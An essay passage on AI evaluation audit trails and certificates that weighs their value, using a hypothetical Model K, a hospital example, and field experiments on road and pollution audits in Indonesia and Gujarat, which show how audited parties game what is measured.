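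People who favour records can reply that the weak arguments would still exist without them and would be harder to attack. A company that has committed to its raw results can't later pretend the score was 18. Stored evidence also lets people correct honest errors. Anthropic found its fourth security incident, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), only because it had kept the transcripts that its first search missed. If a better biology test or a new way of interpreting activations appears in two years, researchers will be able to apply it to Model K only if the developer has kept the weights and answers.

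The case for keeping the evidence seems stronger to anyone who expects outsiders to examine it. If a company keeps its archive closed and publishes only a certificate, the critics are largely right, because the public gets reassurance it cannot check. The certificate's wording also matters. An auditor could write that Model K's records are intact and that the evaluator tested the deployed weights, then state separately that the audit did not examine whether the test measures the danger or whether the limit is reasonable. Companies may resist this wording because it would make a poor advertisement.

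### Do audit trails change what people do?

An audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so Ojewale and colleagues leave questions of causation and responsibility to people who understand the context. In their hypothetical example, doctors at a hospital use an AI assistant to draft notes, and some patients then get late follow-up for abnormal test results. A trail could show when someone changed the assistant's instructions. But the delays might come from a staff shortage in the same month, and the trail would not replace a review of the patients' charts.

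The software demonstration doesn't measure whether an audit trail makes staff more careful or models safer. Measuring that would require field studies. For example, a company could introduce signed records to some teams six months before the others and compare the teams' releases.

An experiment in Indonesia suggests how AI developers might respond to audits. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects, where officials could overstate how much they had spent. Raising the chance of a government audit from about 4% to 100% cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. But the people running the audited projects also hired more of their relatives, which the audits were less likely to punish. AI developers might similarly improve whatever the log covers and become careless about the rest.

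Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. This suggests that audits in Illinois, which lets developers choose and pay their auditors, may achieve less than intended, however good the records are.

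Both experiments gathered their own evidence instead of relying on the official records. Olken's engineers dug samples out of the roads, and the Gujarat team measured the pollution again. A study of AI developers would need something similar, such as surprise tests by evaluators who had not seen the log. Counting the problems in the log would not work, because the number would probably rise as people got better at recording them.
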